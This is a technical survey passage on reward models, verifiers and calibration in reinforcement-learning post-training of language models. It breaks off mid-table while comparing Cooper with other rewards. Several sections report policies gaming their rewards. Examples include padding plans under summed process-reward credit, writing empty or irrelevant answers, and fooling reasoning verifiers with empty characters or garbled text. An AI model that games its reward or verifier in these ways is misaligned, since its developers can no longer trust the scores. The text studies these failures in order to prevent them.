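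A single fit can fail if groups of questions need different corrections. For Laya, using one temperature for all groups raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, because one large group was overconfident and another was underconfident. Setting a separate threshold for each group can solve much of this problem without recalibration. When Khan and Misri aimed for at most 10% errors, one threshold on the original confidences let the model answer 6.9% of the questions. Separate thresholds on the same confidences raised this to 45.4%, close to the 46.3% reached by recalibrating each group.

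Difficulty causes the same problem. Agnihotri and Kapoor's maths fit gave scores that were too low on their full training set but too high on hard problems. Refitting on answers from the full set would raise the scores and worsen the error on hard problems. The judge still ranked answers to hard problems well, so a separate fit should help there. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest using about 100 labelled hard answers, but have not tested this. At the 17% accuracy they measured on hard problems, about 17 of those answers would be right, so 200 would be safer. The developer also needs a way to recognise hard questions without the answer key, such as measuring how often the successor's sampled answers disagree.

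Recalibration should also use the successor's own answers. Shen compared three ways of setting the temperature across the 14 combinations of model and task that temperature scaling could calibrate. A single shared temperature gave an average ECE of 0.157, one per task gave 0.155, and one per combination gave 0.072.

### When recalibration makes calibration worse

A correction can make calibration worse if the data have changed a lot since it was fitted. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested several recalibration methods on ImageNet photographs with five levels of artificial damage, such as blur and noise. The methods worked well on undamaged and slightly damaged images. For one classifier, EVA, however, every method gave a higher ECE than no recalibration at the two highest levels. Temperature scaling raised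 EVA's ECE by 0.018 at level 4 and 0.034 at level 5.

EVA was underconfident on ordinary images, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence. On damaged images, its accuracy fell more than its confidence did. This offset some of the original underconfidence, so the temperature-scaled confidence was too high.

Blurred photographs are a poor model of post-training, but Agnihotri and Kapoor saw the same kind of harm with text. They fitted Platt scaling to their softmax judge on maths answers and applied it to four other domains. ECE rose in all four, including from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction-following tasks. The same procedure lowered the main judge's ECE in every domain. A developer who applies the base model's correction to the successor should therefore also test the uncorrected scores and keep whichever version has the lower Brier score.

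### Correcting a yes-or-no verifier

Some verifiers only accept or reject an answer, which leaves no score to recalibrate. If the developer knows how often the verifier makes each kind of mistake, the policy's accuracy still follows from the share of answers that pass. Let FPR be the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and FNR the false negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. Then

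pass rate = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × accuracy,

and solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (pass rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge has an FPR of roughly 0.10 and an FNR of roughly 0.35 on hard problems. At those rates, a pass rate of 0.1935 implies an accuracy of (0.1935 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.35) = 0.0935 / 0.55 = 0.17.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the verifier's error rates to correct rewards during training. Putting each verdict into the formula as a pass rate of 1 or 0 gives a reward of 1.64 for an accepted answer and −0.18 for a rejected one. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. This assumes the verifier's error rates are the same for every question.

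*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) points out that the correction does nothing in standard GRPO, because the group normalisation cancels it. The paper therefore changes or omits the division by the group's standard deviation. In one test without the division, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a reward model's verdicts scored 59.2% on school maths problems with the correction and 52.5% without it. But if the error rates are the same for all questions, the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1 / (1 − FPR − FNR). Some of the gain may therefore come from giving the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty, which a developer could do without knowing the error rates.

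El Mansouri and colleagues estimated that this reward model accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones. They made the wrong answers by altering numbers in correct solutions. A policy's own mistakes are probably harder to spot, so the reward model may have accepted more than 2% of wrong answers during training.

Cai and colleagues propose a second correction that needs only the false negative rate. A small language model rechecks some of the rejected answers during training, which keeps the estimate of that rate current. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that this correction gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the uncorrected reward with real verifiers. It also reports a study in which the correction failed even when given the true error rates, because the answer key contained wrong answers that matched the model's own mistakes.

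### When the error rates drift

Suppose the policy's mistakes become more convincing, and the false positive rate rises from 0.10 to 0.20 while accuracy stays at 0.17. The pass rate rises to 0.2765, and the formula with the old rates gives an accuracy of 0.32. The policy seems to have nearly doubled its accuracy without improving at all. In general, the error in the estimate is

[(rise in FPR) × (1 − accuracy) − (rise in FNR) × accuracy] / (1 − old FPR − old FNR).

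At an accuracy of 17%, wrong answers outnumber correct ones about five to one, so drift in the false positive rate matters about five times as much as equal drift in the false negative rate. Rechecking rejected answers cannot detect drift in the false positive rate, because false positives are wrong answers that were accepted.

The drift could be large. In *Variation in Verification*, one verifier accepted 32% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. A single round of post-training would usually change a policy by less than the difference between those two models. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained for 50 steps on hard problems, and the false positive rate stayed between 9% and 10%.

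How often the developer needs to re-estimate the rates depends on how fast they drift and how much error the developer can tolerate. In the example, keeping the error in the accuracy estimate below 5 points means re-estimating before the false positive rate has moved by 0.05 × 0.55 / 0.83, or about 3 points. If that rate rises by one point every 100 steps, the developer needs new estimates about every 300 steps. The speed of the drift is unknown at first, so it makes sense to measure the rates before training and again after 50 or 100 steps, and to lengthen the interval only if the two estimates agree. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the rates on the policy's own answers at least at the start and end of training.

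Measuring a false positive rate of 10% to within 3 points takes about 400 wrong answers. At an accuracy of 17%, that means labelling about 480 answers in total. The share of correct answers among those 480 would estimate accuracy to within 3.4 points, compared with about 5.5 points for the corrected pass rate. If the rates drift so quickly that every checkpoint needs new labels, it is better to estimate accuracy directly from the labels and use the correction only for rewards.

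## What goes wrong when the policy is trained on the predictor's scores

When a developer uses the predictor's scores as the reward, a calibration error matters only if it changes the policy update. GRPO removes some errors before they affect that update.

### Which calibration errors reach the update

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't change the advantages. The table shows two invented groups of four answers. Only the first answer in each group is right.

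| Answer | Outcome | Group A score | Group A advantage | Group B score | Group B advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | +1.73 | 0.60 | +0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.58 | 0.70 | +1.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.58 | 0.10 | −0.99 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.58 | 0.10 | −0.99 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 |

The predictor's harmful errors are those that differ between answers to the same question. The scores in group A are 35 points too high on average, but they give the same advantages as exact rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The scores in group B are only 12.5 points too high on average and have a slightly better Brier score (0.17 versus 0.19), but they give the largest advantage to a wrong answer.

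Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a case of this cancellation in their own code. They trained judges with GRPO and gave correct verdicts an extra point if the judge was also reliable when the two texts swapped places. Within a group, the bonus raised the reward for every correct verdict from 1 to 2, so it had almost no effect after normalisation.

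The division also magnifies small differences. Suppose all four answers to a question are wrong and score 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. Their advantages are the same as in group A, whereas an exact checker would give this group no signal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a learned reward as true quality plus noise and shows that the division amplifies the noise when the answers are close in quality. Omitting the division improved results with noisy learned rewards and made little difference in maths with rewards of 1 or 0. *Kevin* (2025) reports a related problem when training models to write code for graphics processors. When a small model couldn't write a working program, the only answers with a positive reward were probably ones that cheated the test, and normalisation reinforced them disproportionately.

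Hard questions also get extra weight. For rewards of 1 or 0 and large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO weights an improvement on a question with success rate p by 1 / √(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.05. A predictor that misjudges hard questions therefore harms training more than its average error suggests.

### When the absolute level matters

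Scores do need to be at the right level if a developer uses a cut-off to turn them into rewards of 1 or 0. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested AceMath-7B-RM, a maths reward model with unbounded scores, on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check automatically. With a cut-off of 1, the model accepted 92% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones. Raising the cut-off to 7 reduced these figures to 62% and 18%. If every score fell by 6 points and the cut-off stayed at 1, the rewards would change in the same way, even though the ranking would stay the same.

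The level of the predictor's scores also matters if some rewards in a group come from an answer key. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts one of four answers, which gets a reward of 1, and the predictor scores the rest. It gives 0.7 to a right answer in a format the checker doesn't recognise, and 0.5 to each of the two wrong answers. The unrecognised right answer has an advantage of +0.12. If the predictor's scores were all 0.2 lower, that advantage would be −0.09, and training would make the answer less likely.

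The third case is when training compares scores across questions. If the algorithm subtracts one average for the whole batch instead of one for each question, it rewards every answer to a question whose answers the predictor overrates. If it subtracts each question's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a question whose scores are too close together has too little influence. A developer who uses the scores to choose training questions also needs a given score to correspond to the same probability of correctness on every question.

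### Overoptimisation and its curve

Training the policy on the predictor's scores favours answers that the predictor overrates. As the policy runs out of real improvements to make, a larger share of the remaining gains in score comes from these answers, which leads to overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe the simplest case, in which the score is true quality plus independent noise. If both follow bell curves, an extra point of score brings on average

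Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

points of quality. If quality varies four times as much as the noise, that is 0.8 points. Noise of this kind makes the score too optimistic but never makes quality fall. For quality to fall, the policy must move to answers on which the score no longer tracks quality. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data but not beyond a certain length.

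To measure the whole curve, Gao and colleagues needed far more quality judgements than people could provide. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality, or "gold" reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward R followed

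R = d(α − βd) for choosing the best of n answers,

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they fade. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α / 2β with a height of α² / 4β, so halving β doubles the peak reward and allows four times the KL divergence before the reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

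Larger proxies had a smaller β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score, so a KL limit set for one method does not suit the other.

Later work supports the general shape of these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* added the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the largest possible gain in quality is roughly proportional to

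√min(log M, K).

The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6 and the ceiling by about 40%. The experiments confirmed the dependence on M for best-of-n and reweighted samples, but did not include reinforcement learning.

Raychev and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on stored texts poorly predicts how well it works as a reward. They trained creative-writing policies for about 460 steps and used a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. A judge that agreed with the gold standard on 79.2% of stored story pairs trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge, which agreed on 82.3%. Judges that reasoned before each verdict were more accurate than judges that gave only a verdict, but the policies they trained had lower peak ratings in seven of eight comparisons.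 Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost an average of 130 rating points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained with verdict-only judges.

A larger policy could reach its peak sooner, unlike in the 2022 experiments. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320. The gold model gave verdicts without reasoning, which may have favoured judges of the same kind. When another language model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from a policy trained with a verdict-only judge in 42 pairs, just over half.

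### How policies exploited rewards for reasoning

With a process reward model (PRM), the way the algorithm combines the step scores can itself make the reward exploitable. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained a PRM on human judgements of individual steps and used it as the reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and two related models. The standard method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. The table compares this method with the paper's alternative on an invented solution with an error in step 4.

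| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe a plan | +0.8 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
| 2. Discuss the plan | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| 3. Begin the calculation | +0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| 4. Make an error | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| 5. State the result | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The sum encourages planning and discourages calculation, so a policy can raise its reward by planning at length and never solving the problem. Training with the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

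The alternative gives the worst step's score to that step and every earlier one, and gives later steps nothing. An extra step cannot raise a minimum, so padding no longer increases the reward. Training then stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The best checkpoint's scores on the five benchmarks average 48.3%, the same as for a policy trained with the answer key (Cheng and colleagues print an average of 49.3% for the PRM, which does not match their individual scores). The PRM-trained policy also reached the same accuracy on MATH500 in about 30% as many training steps as the answer-key policy.

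At step 270, however, the PRM's reward rose while accuracy fell sharply. The policy had begun to write irrelevant or empty answers. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its scores could not reflect whether anything followed. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually failed this way.

Policies have also exploited verifiers that can compare an answer with a reference answer, even though this makes the verifier's task easier. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) used language models to recheck maths answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, since the checker missed about 14% of right answers. The policy scored 57.3% on average when an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model did the rechecking, compared with 55.0% for the checker alone. Fine-tuning that model for verification raised its precision on stored answers from 0.68 to 0.73 and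 its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but the policy trained with the fine-tuned model did worse, scoring 55.6% at its best checkpoint.

Huang and colleagues found that some fine-tuned verifiers accepted responses containing certain patterns whether or not the answer was correct, and that policies learned to produce those patterns. In separate tests, empty characters or garbled text easily fooled verifiers that reason before giving a verdict. Verifiers that output only a verdict were much more robust, and a training run with one of them showed no exploitation. These results and those of Raychev and colleagues make a verdict-only predictor the safer first choice as a reward, although neither study separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of how the models were trained.

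*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that policies exploit neural reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning. It used none for reasoning, both for this reason and because retraining the reward model would have taken much more computing power and complicated the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises DeepSeek-R1's further objections to process reward models: it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right.

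Scale is an important part of their argument. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained only with rule-based rewards, for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. For general requests, the developers did use learned preference rewards, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

### Where a frozen reward held up

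Several frozen rewards have lasted through training in more recent runs. The table compares five runs on reasoning tasks.

| Frozen reward | Has a reference answer? | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnihotri and Kapoor's 27B judge | No | 100 steps | Held up |
| 7B reward model, easily checked maths | No | More than 150 steps | Held up |
| The same reward model, maths that is hard to check | No | 150 steps | Accuracy fell to almost zero |
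| 7B PRM with minimum-based credit | No | 270 steps | Exploited |
| Language-model verifier, general questions | Yes | Probably thousands of steps | Held up |

The second and third rows come from Tao and colleagues, who used the same reward model on different sets of problems. On hard-to-check problems, its average score rose from under 5 to over 40, while the policy's accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100. On easily checked problems, the score rose more slowly and accuracy settled at around 80%. The reward model had been trained on easily checked problems, so it was probably least reliable on the hard-to-check ones, where the developers most needed it.

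The last row comes from *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a verifier-free method and compares it with runs that used a verifier. The runs with a verifier raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 47.2% to 63.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 59.8% to 65.9% for Qwen3-8B. MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, so these results do not depend on the verifier's judgement. The verifier-free method ran for 3,000 to 4,000 steps of 128 answers, and the comparison runs were probably of similar length.

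A short run is weak evidence that a reward is safe. Cheng and colleagues' policy began to exploit the PRM after writing about 138,000 answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor's entire run used 25,600 answers. Cheng and colleagues' run reached that number at step 50, when training still looked healthy.

A stronger judge seems to help, particularly when answers are hard to check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found little difference between rule-based and model-based verifiers on competition problems with numerical answers, but found that a strong verifier was very important on data that was harder to verify. In Raychev and colleagues' runs with a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak rating was 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge and 1,488 with a 4-billion one. The first row of the table combines the strongest judge, relative to its policy, with the shortest run, so it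 can't separate the effect of judge strength from that of run length.

Accuracy gain is a rough proxy for how far training moved the policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy gained under 5 points on MATH500, while Qwen3-4B with the verifier gained almost 16 on MMLU-Pro. So the frozen reward that clearly kept working through the largest change here was the verifier, which could compare each answer with a reference.

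### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty subtracts λ times the KL divergence from the average reward. The policy that does best under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_base(y | x) × e^(s(y) / λ),

where s(y) is the answer's score. Suppose 0.1% of the base model's answers have a misleading layout that earns 0.95, and all the others score 0.45. With λ = 0.2, the share of misleading answers rises to 1.2%. With λ = 0.1 it rises to 13%, and with λ = 0.05 to 96%. A small change in the penalty can therefore decide whether the policy exploits an error. But the penalty holds back real improvements equally. A right answer that starts at 0.1% and outscores the rest by 0.5 would have the same shares.

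This agrees with what Gao and colleagues observed. The penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence and acted like stopping earlier, though they warn that the result may depend on the training settings. Raychev and colleagues varied the corresponding coefficient in their training method and got the highest quality with the weakest setting. The peak rating rose from 357 with a coefficient of 0.1 to 1,122 with 0.002, so a strong penalty can lower quality more than the overoptimisation it prevents would.

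Developers can also change the reference model from which they measure the policy's distance. *DeepSeek-R1* replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The penalty then limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it eventually goes.

Early stopping works if the developer can tell when quality has peaked. The score cannot show this because it usually keeps rising. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs with a reasoning judge, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. A developer who saves checkpoints and labels some answers from each can return to the best checkpoint. The checkpoints need to be frequent because collapse can be sudden. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's reward, the answer checker began to accept some long, repetitive answers, and training collapsed within five steps.

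### Conservative ensembles

A conservative ensemble rewards an answer with the lowest of several predictors' scores, or with their average minus a penalty for disagreement. It protects against errors that only some of the predictors make. Suppose each of five predictors gives 1% of wrong answers a score above 0.9. If their errors were independent, all five would do so for only one wrong answer in ten billion. If half of each predictor's errors were shared by all five, the lowest score would still be above 0.9 for 0.5% of wrong answers, and training could make those answers common.

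This fits the results of Wolf and colleagues, who reduced the collapse towards one topic by using the lowest score as the reward, and of Eisenstein and colleagues, whose ensembles still rewarded formulaic answers. Using the lowest score can also discourage new kinds of correct solution, because predictors are likely to disagree most about unfamiliar answers. This scoring error differs between answers to the same question, so GRPO's normalisation does not remove it.

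### Combining the score with a rule-based checker

Where an answer key exists, a developer can limit the predictor to distinctions that a rule-based checker cannot make. HERO (hybrid ensemble reward optimisation), a method from Tao and colleagues, first groups the answers to a question by whether the checker accepted them. It then rescales the reward model's scores within each group, so that rejected answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted answers between 0.95 and 1.05.

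For example, suppose the checker accepts two answers with scores of 6 and 2, and rejects two with scores of 9 and 1. Training on the raw scores would most strongly reinforce the rejected answer that scored 9, with an advantage of +1.41. HERO gives the four answers rewards of 1.05, 0.95, 0.05 and −0.05, in the same order, so the advantage of the answer that scored 9 falls to −0.90.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 problems whose answers are easy to check. They tested it on four benchmarks whose answers are also easy to check and on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check.

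| Reward | Four benchmarks, average | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Checker alone | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Weighted sum of the two, best of three weights | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The weighted sum barely improved on the checker, so the gain comes from how HERO combines the two signals. Replacing the reward model with one ten times as large made little difference. Most of the benefit came from distinguishing among rejected answers. Tao and colleagues got 61.4% and 68.4% when they rescaled only the scores of those answers.

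HERO offers less protection when the checker rejects every answer in a group. Only the reward model then separates the answers, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would turn rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 into full-sized advantages. Such groups are common on problems that are hard to check. After training on 2,000 of those problems, the model scored 59.0% on HardVerify-Math with HERO, 59.2% with the reward model alone, and 58.4% with the checker alone.

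HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a question by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. The same normalisation would cancel this weight unless the developer omits the division by the standard deviation or applies the weight afterwards. Removing the weight lowered the two results to 60.8% and 69.4%, which suggests that HERO's implementation avoids the cancellation, unless the difference is noise between runs.

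An answer key for a small share of the problems can also help. Cheng and colleagues supplied one for about 800 of 8,000 problems and used the PRM, with minimum-based credit, on all of them. Training remained stable, and the policy no longer learned to write empty answers. Average accuracy reached 53.3%, 5 points more than with the PRM alone, but this gain is less well supported because 4.5 of those points came from one benchmark of 40 problems.

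## Reweighting, retraining or co-training the predictor

If the predictor ranks the successor's answers worse than it ranked the base model's, recalibration is not enough, and the developer must change the predictor itself. The options differ mainly in the new data they need. Reweighting uses only the old labels, some methods also use unlabelled answers from the successor, and retraining needs new labels, either in occasional batches or throughout training.

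### Reusing the old labels

The old labels of finished answers remain valid after post-training, because only the frequency of each answer has changed. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each old answer the weight

w(x, y) = π_new(y | x) / π_base(y | x)

when fitting the predictor. In the earlier example of two answer types that both scored 0.8, type A's share fell from 75% to 25% and type B's rose from 25% to 75%. Type A answers therefore get a weight of 1/3 and type B answers a weight of 3. The weighted accuracy at a score of 0.8 is

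0.75 × (1/3) × 0.90 + 0.25 × 3 × 0.50 = 0.60,

which is the successor's true accuracy, found without a single new label. Computing the weights takes only the two models' token probabilities for the stored answers. A developer can use the same weights when fitting Platt scaling.

Ackermann and colleagues built a training method on this idea, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling. Their reward model learns from pairs of answers, so the weight of a pair is the product of the two answers' ratios. The method runs as follows:

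1. Sample pairs of answers from the starting policy, label the better one in each pair, and fit a reward model with equal weights.
2. Train the policy on that reward model for 100,000 samples, with a KL penalty.
3. Compute the weight of every old pair under the new policy, and fit a new reward model to the same pairs with those weights.
4. Continue training the policy on the new reward model. Measure the KL penalty from the policy as it stood at the start of this round, and reset the value model and the optimiser.
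5. Repeat steps 3 and 4.

The experiments used a larger reward model in place of human judges. With three rounds, Pythia-1B's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training on the first reward model. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figure rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. Gains on chatbot requests were smaller, about 3 points. The extra fitting increased the running time from 549 to 653 minutes.

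### Why the weights explode

An answer's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the successor makes each token of a 200-token answer 1.02 times as probable as the base model did, the weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. If it makes each token of another 200-token answer 0.98 times as probable, the weight is about 0.018. The first answer then counts about 3,000 times as much as the second, although the two models barely differ on any single token. For a 5,000-token chain of reasoning, a ratio of 1.02 per token gives a weight of about 10⁴³.

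A few answers with huge weights can dominate the fit. The usual measure of the damage is the effective number of labels,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the earlier example, training raised the share of answers with a misleading layout from 0.1% to 30%. Among 10,000 labelled base-model answers, about ten have that layout, and each gets a weight of 300. These large weights reduce the effective number of labels to only about 110. They also loosen Ackermann and colleagues' error bound, which is proportional to the largest weight. Doubling that weight therefore requires roughly four times as many labels for the same guarantee.

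The standard remedy is to raise the weights to a power η between 0 and 1, which reduces the variance but corrects less of the shift. Ackermann and colleagues used η = 0.001, which turns a weight of 52 into 1.004. The new reward model is therefore fitted to almost the same data as the old one, so the weights seem unlikely to explain much of the gain.

In the paper's ablation, which had one run per variant, about two thirds of the gain came without any reweighting. Ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty, while keeping the first reward model, raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The rest of the gain could come from the weights or from fitting a new reward model with slightly different errors. Refitting with equal weights would separate the two. Results showed no trend across values of η from 0.001 to 0.03. The study supports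 the procedure as a whole much better than it supports importance weighting, and it measured win rates rather than calibration.

Reweighting therefore suits short answers and small policy changes. If the effective number of labels is below a few hundred, the developer should collect new labels.

To update a probe, the developer first runs the stored answers through the successor once, then refits the probe on the new hidden states with the old labels. For value models and PRMs that predict the chance of success, the old labels are also out of date. In principle, a developer can weight each stored rollout by the ratio for its continuation, but these weights also become extremely large when continuations are long.

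### Learning from unlabelled answers

Several methods use the new policy's answers without labelling them. Each replaces the missing labels with an assumption.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, assume that the same features separate good answers from bad ones in both labelled and unlabelled data, once the model ignores whatever distinguishes the two sets. Their method, DIAL, adds two outputs to a language model, a reward and a critic. The critic learns to score labelled answers above unlabelled ones, with a penalty on how steeply its score can change. The gap between its average scores on the two sets estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Training adjusts the language model's internal representations to shrink this gap while fitting the reward output to the labelled preferences.

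DIAL was more accurate than a reward model trained on the labelled data alone. Accuracy rose from 0.621 to 0.661 when preferences learned in English were transferred to Korean, Thai and Chinese, from 0.671 to 0.703 when the text changed from polished to messy, and from 0.845 to 0.920 with ten labelled examples and 130,000 unlabelled ones. None of these tests compared a policy before and after post-training.

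Matching the representations of old and new answers completely would damage a correctness predictor's calibration. If both sets of answers have the same distribution inside the model, their scores do too, and so the average score is the same. A predictor calibrated on the old answers would therefore miss any change in the fraction of answers that are correct. This problem doesn't show up in preference data, because exactly one answer in every pair is the better one, whichever policy wrote them.

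*MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that a reward model's scores for different answers to the same prompt moved closer together as training changed the policy. Its method assumes that a good reward model should spread these scores apart. Each step starts with a trial adjustment to the reward model's parameters that increases the spread on unlabelled new answers. The method then calculates, from the adjusted parameters, what change would better fit the old preference pairs, and applies that change to the original parameters. Old pairs have more influence when learning from them also separates the scores of the new answers.

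Repeating the process improved the policy for three or four rounds. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the policy to the starting model in 39% of comparisons after the first round, then in 62%, 73% and 67% after the next three. The reward kept rising in the fourth round, although GPT-4 preferred the policy less often than after the third. The assumption also fails when a policy answers a question correctly every time, because those answers should all score near 1 and spreading their scores would make the predictor worse.

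*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) assumes that the most common answer is the best. The method samples ten answers per instruction and groups them by meaning. If the largest group is big enough, the method pairs an answer from that group with one from outside it and labels the first as better. Retraining the reward model on these pairs and the earlier human-labeled pairs, then retraining the policy, raised the policy's win rate against a reference model from 46.8% to 50.2%.

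Ackermann and colleagues' own implementation of this method did worse than ordinary training in three of four tests, although it had fewer training samples in the summarisation tests. For a correctness predictor, the assumption amounts to using majority votes as labels. If seven of ten sampled answers share the same mistake, the predictor learns to treat the mistake as correct, even though a developer most needs it to catch errors of this kind.

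Adapting a predictor with unlabelled answers can therefore improve its ranking when the assumption holds, but the developer still needs labels to recalibrate its probabilities.

### Retraining on fresh labels

Retraining in rounds needs the fewest assumptions. A round could go as follows:

1. Sample the current policy's answers to questions like those the predictor will face, and label a random selection.
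2. Set aside about 400 labelled answers for testing.
3. Retrain the predictor on the rest, mixed with labelled answers from earlier rounds.
4. Recalibrate it on recent answers only, then test it on the ones set aside.

The random selection matters because, if the developer labels only answers that the predictor accepted, the new data contain none of the correct answers that it wrongly rejected.

Mixing older answers into the retraining data helps keep the predictor from forgetting what it learned earlier. Suppose the policy learns to earn high scores with a misleading layout, and a round of retraining teaches the predictor to reject it. The policy stops using the layout, so later batches contain no examples of it. A predictor trained only on those batches may gradually stop rejecting the layout, and the policy can learn to use it again.

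But a mixture of answers from different policies has its own base rate. If half the training answers come from a base model that is right 44% of the time and half from a successor that is right 71% of the time, 57.5% of them are correct on average. A predictor that cannot tell from the text which policy wrote an answer will tend to score the successor's answers too low, so step 4 uses only recent answers.

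*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a language model to write critiques of answers and a second model to predict how good each critique is. Only part of the data has human feedback. The second model may become miscalibrated as the critiques change, so every iteration first updates it on critiques from the human-labelled part, then uses it to score critiques from the unlabelled part.

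### Cooper and its incomplete checker

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the predictor using an automatic checker that misses many right answers. The checker, Math-Verify, extracts the final answer with fixed rules and compares it with a reference. In a test on stored maths answers, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were right, a precision of 96%. But the set contained 549 right answers, so its recall was only 63%. Most of the right answers it missed were probably in formats that its rules did not cover.

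Cooper's reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the question, a reference answer and the policy's answer. Hong and colleagues first trained it on 58,700 answers from 11 language models, keeping only answers on which Math-Verify and a language-model judge agreed. Each training step then has six parts:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. GRPO turns the scores into advantages and updates the policy.
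4. For each question, the program picks at random one answer that Math-Verify accepted. This is the positive example.
5. An assistant language model rewrites that answer so that it reaches a wrong result. If Math-Verify doesn't reject the new version, the assistant tries again. This is the negative example.
6. The reward model learns to score the positive example above the negative one, by minimising −log σ(R₊ − R₋), where R₊ and R₋ are its scores before conversion to probabilities. Questions without a valid pair are skipped.

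This setup uses the checker well because its acceptances are reliable enough to serve as labels, while the reward model can still reward correct answers in formats the checker misses. A rejection is normally weaker evidence, since Math-Verify rejects 37% of correct answers. But here the rewritten answer starts from one the checker could parse, so a rejection is more likely to mean that the result is wrong.

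Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with Math-Verify alone and with the same reward model kept fixed. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of maths problems.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
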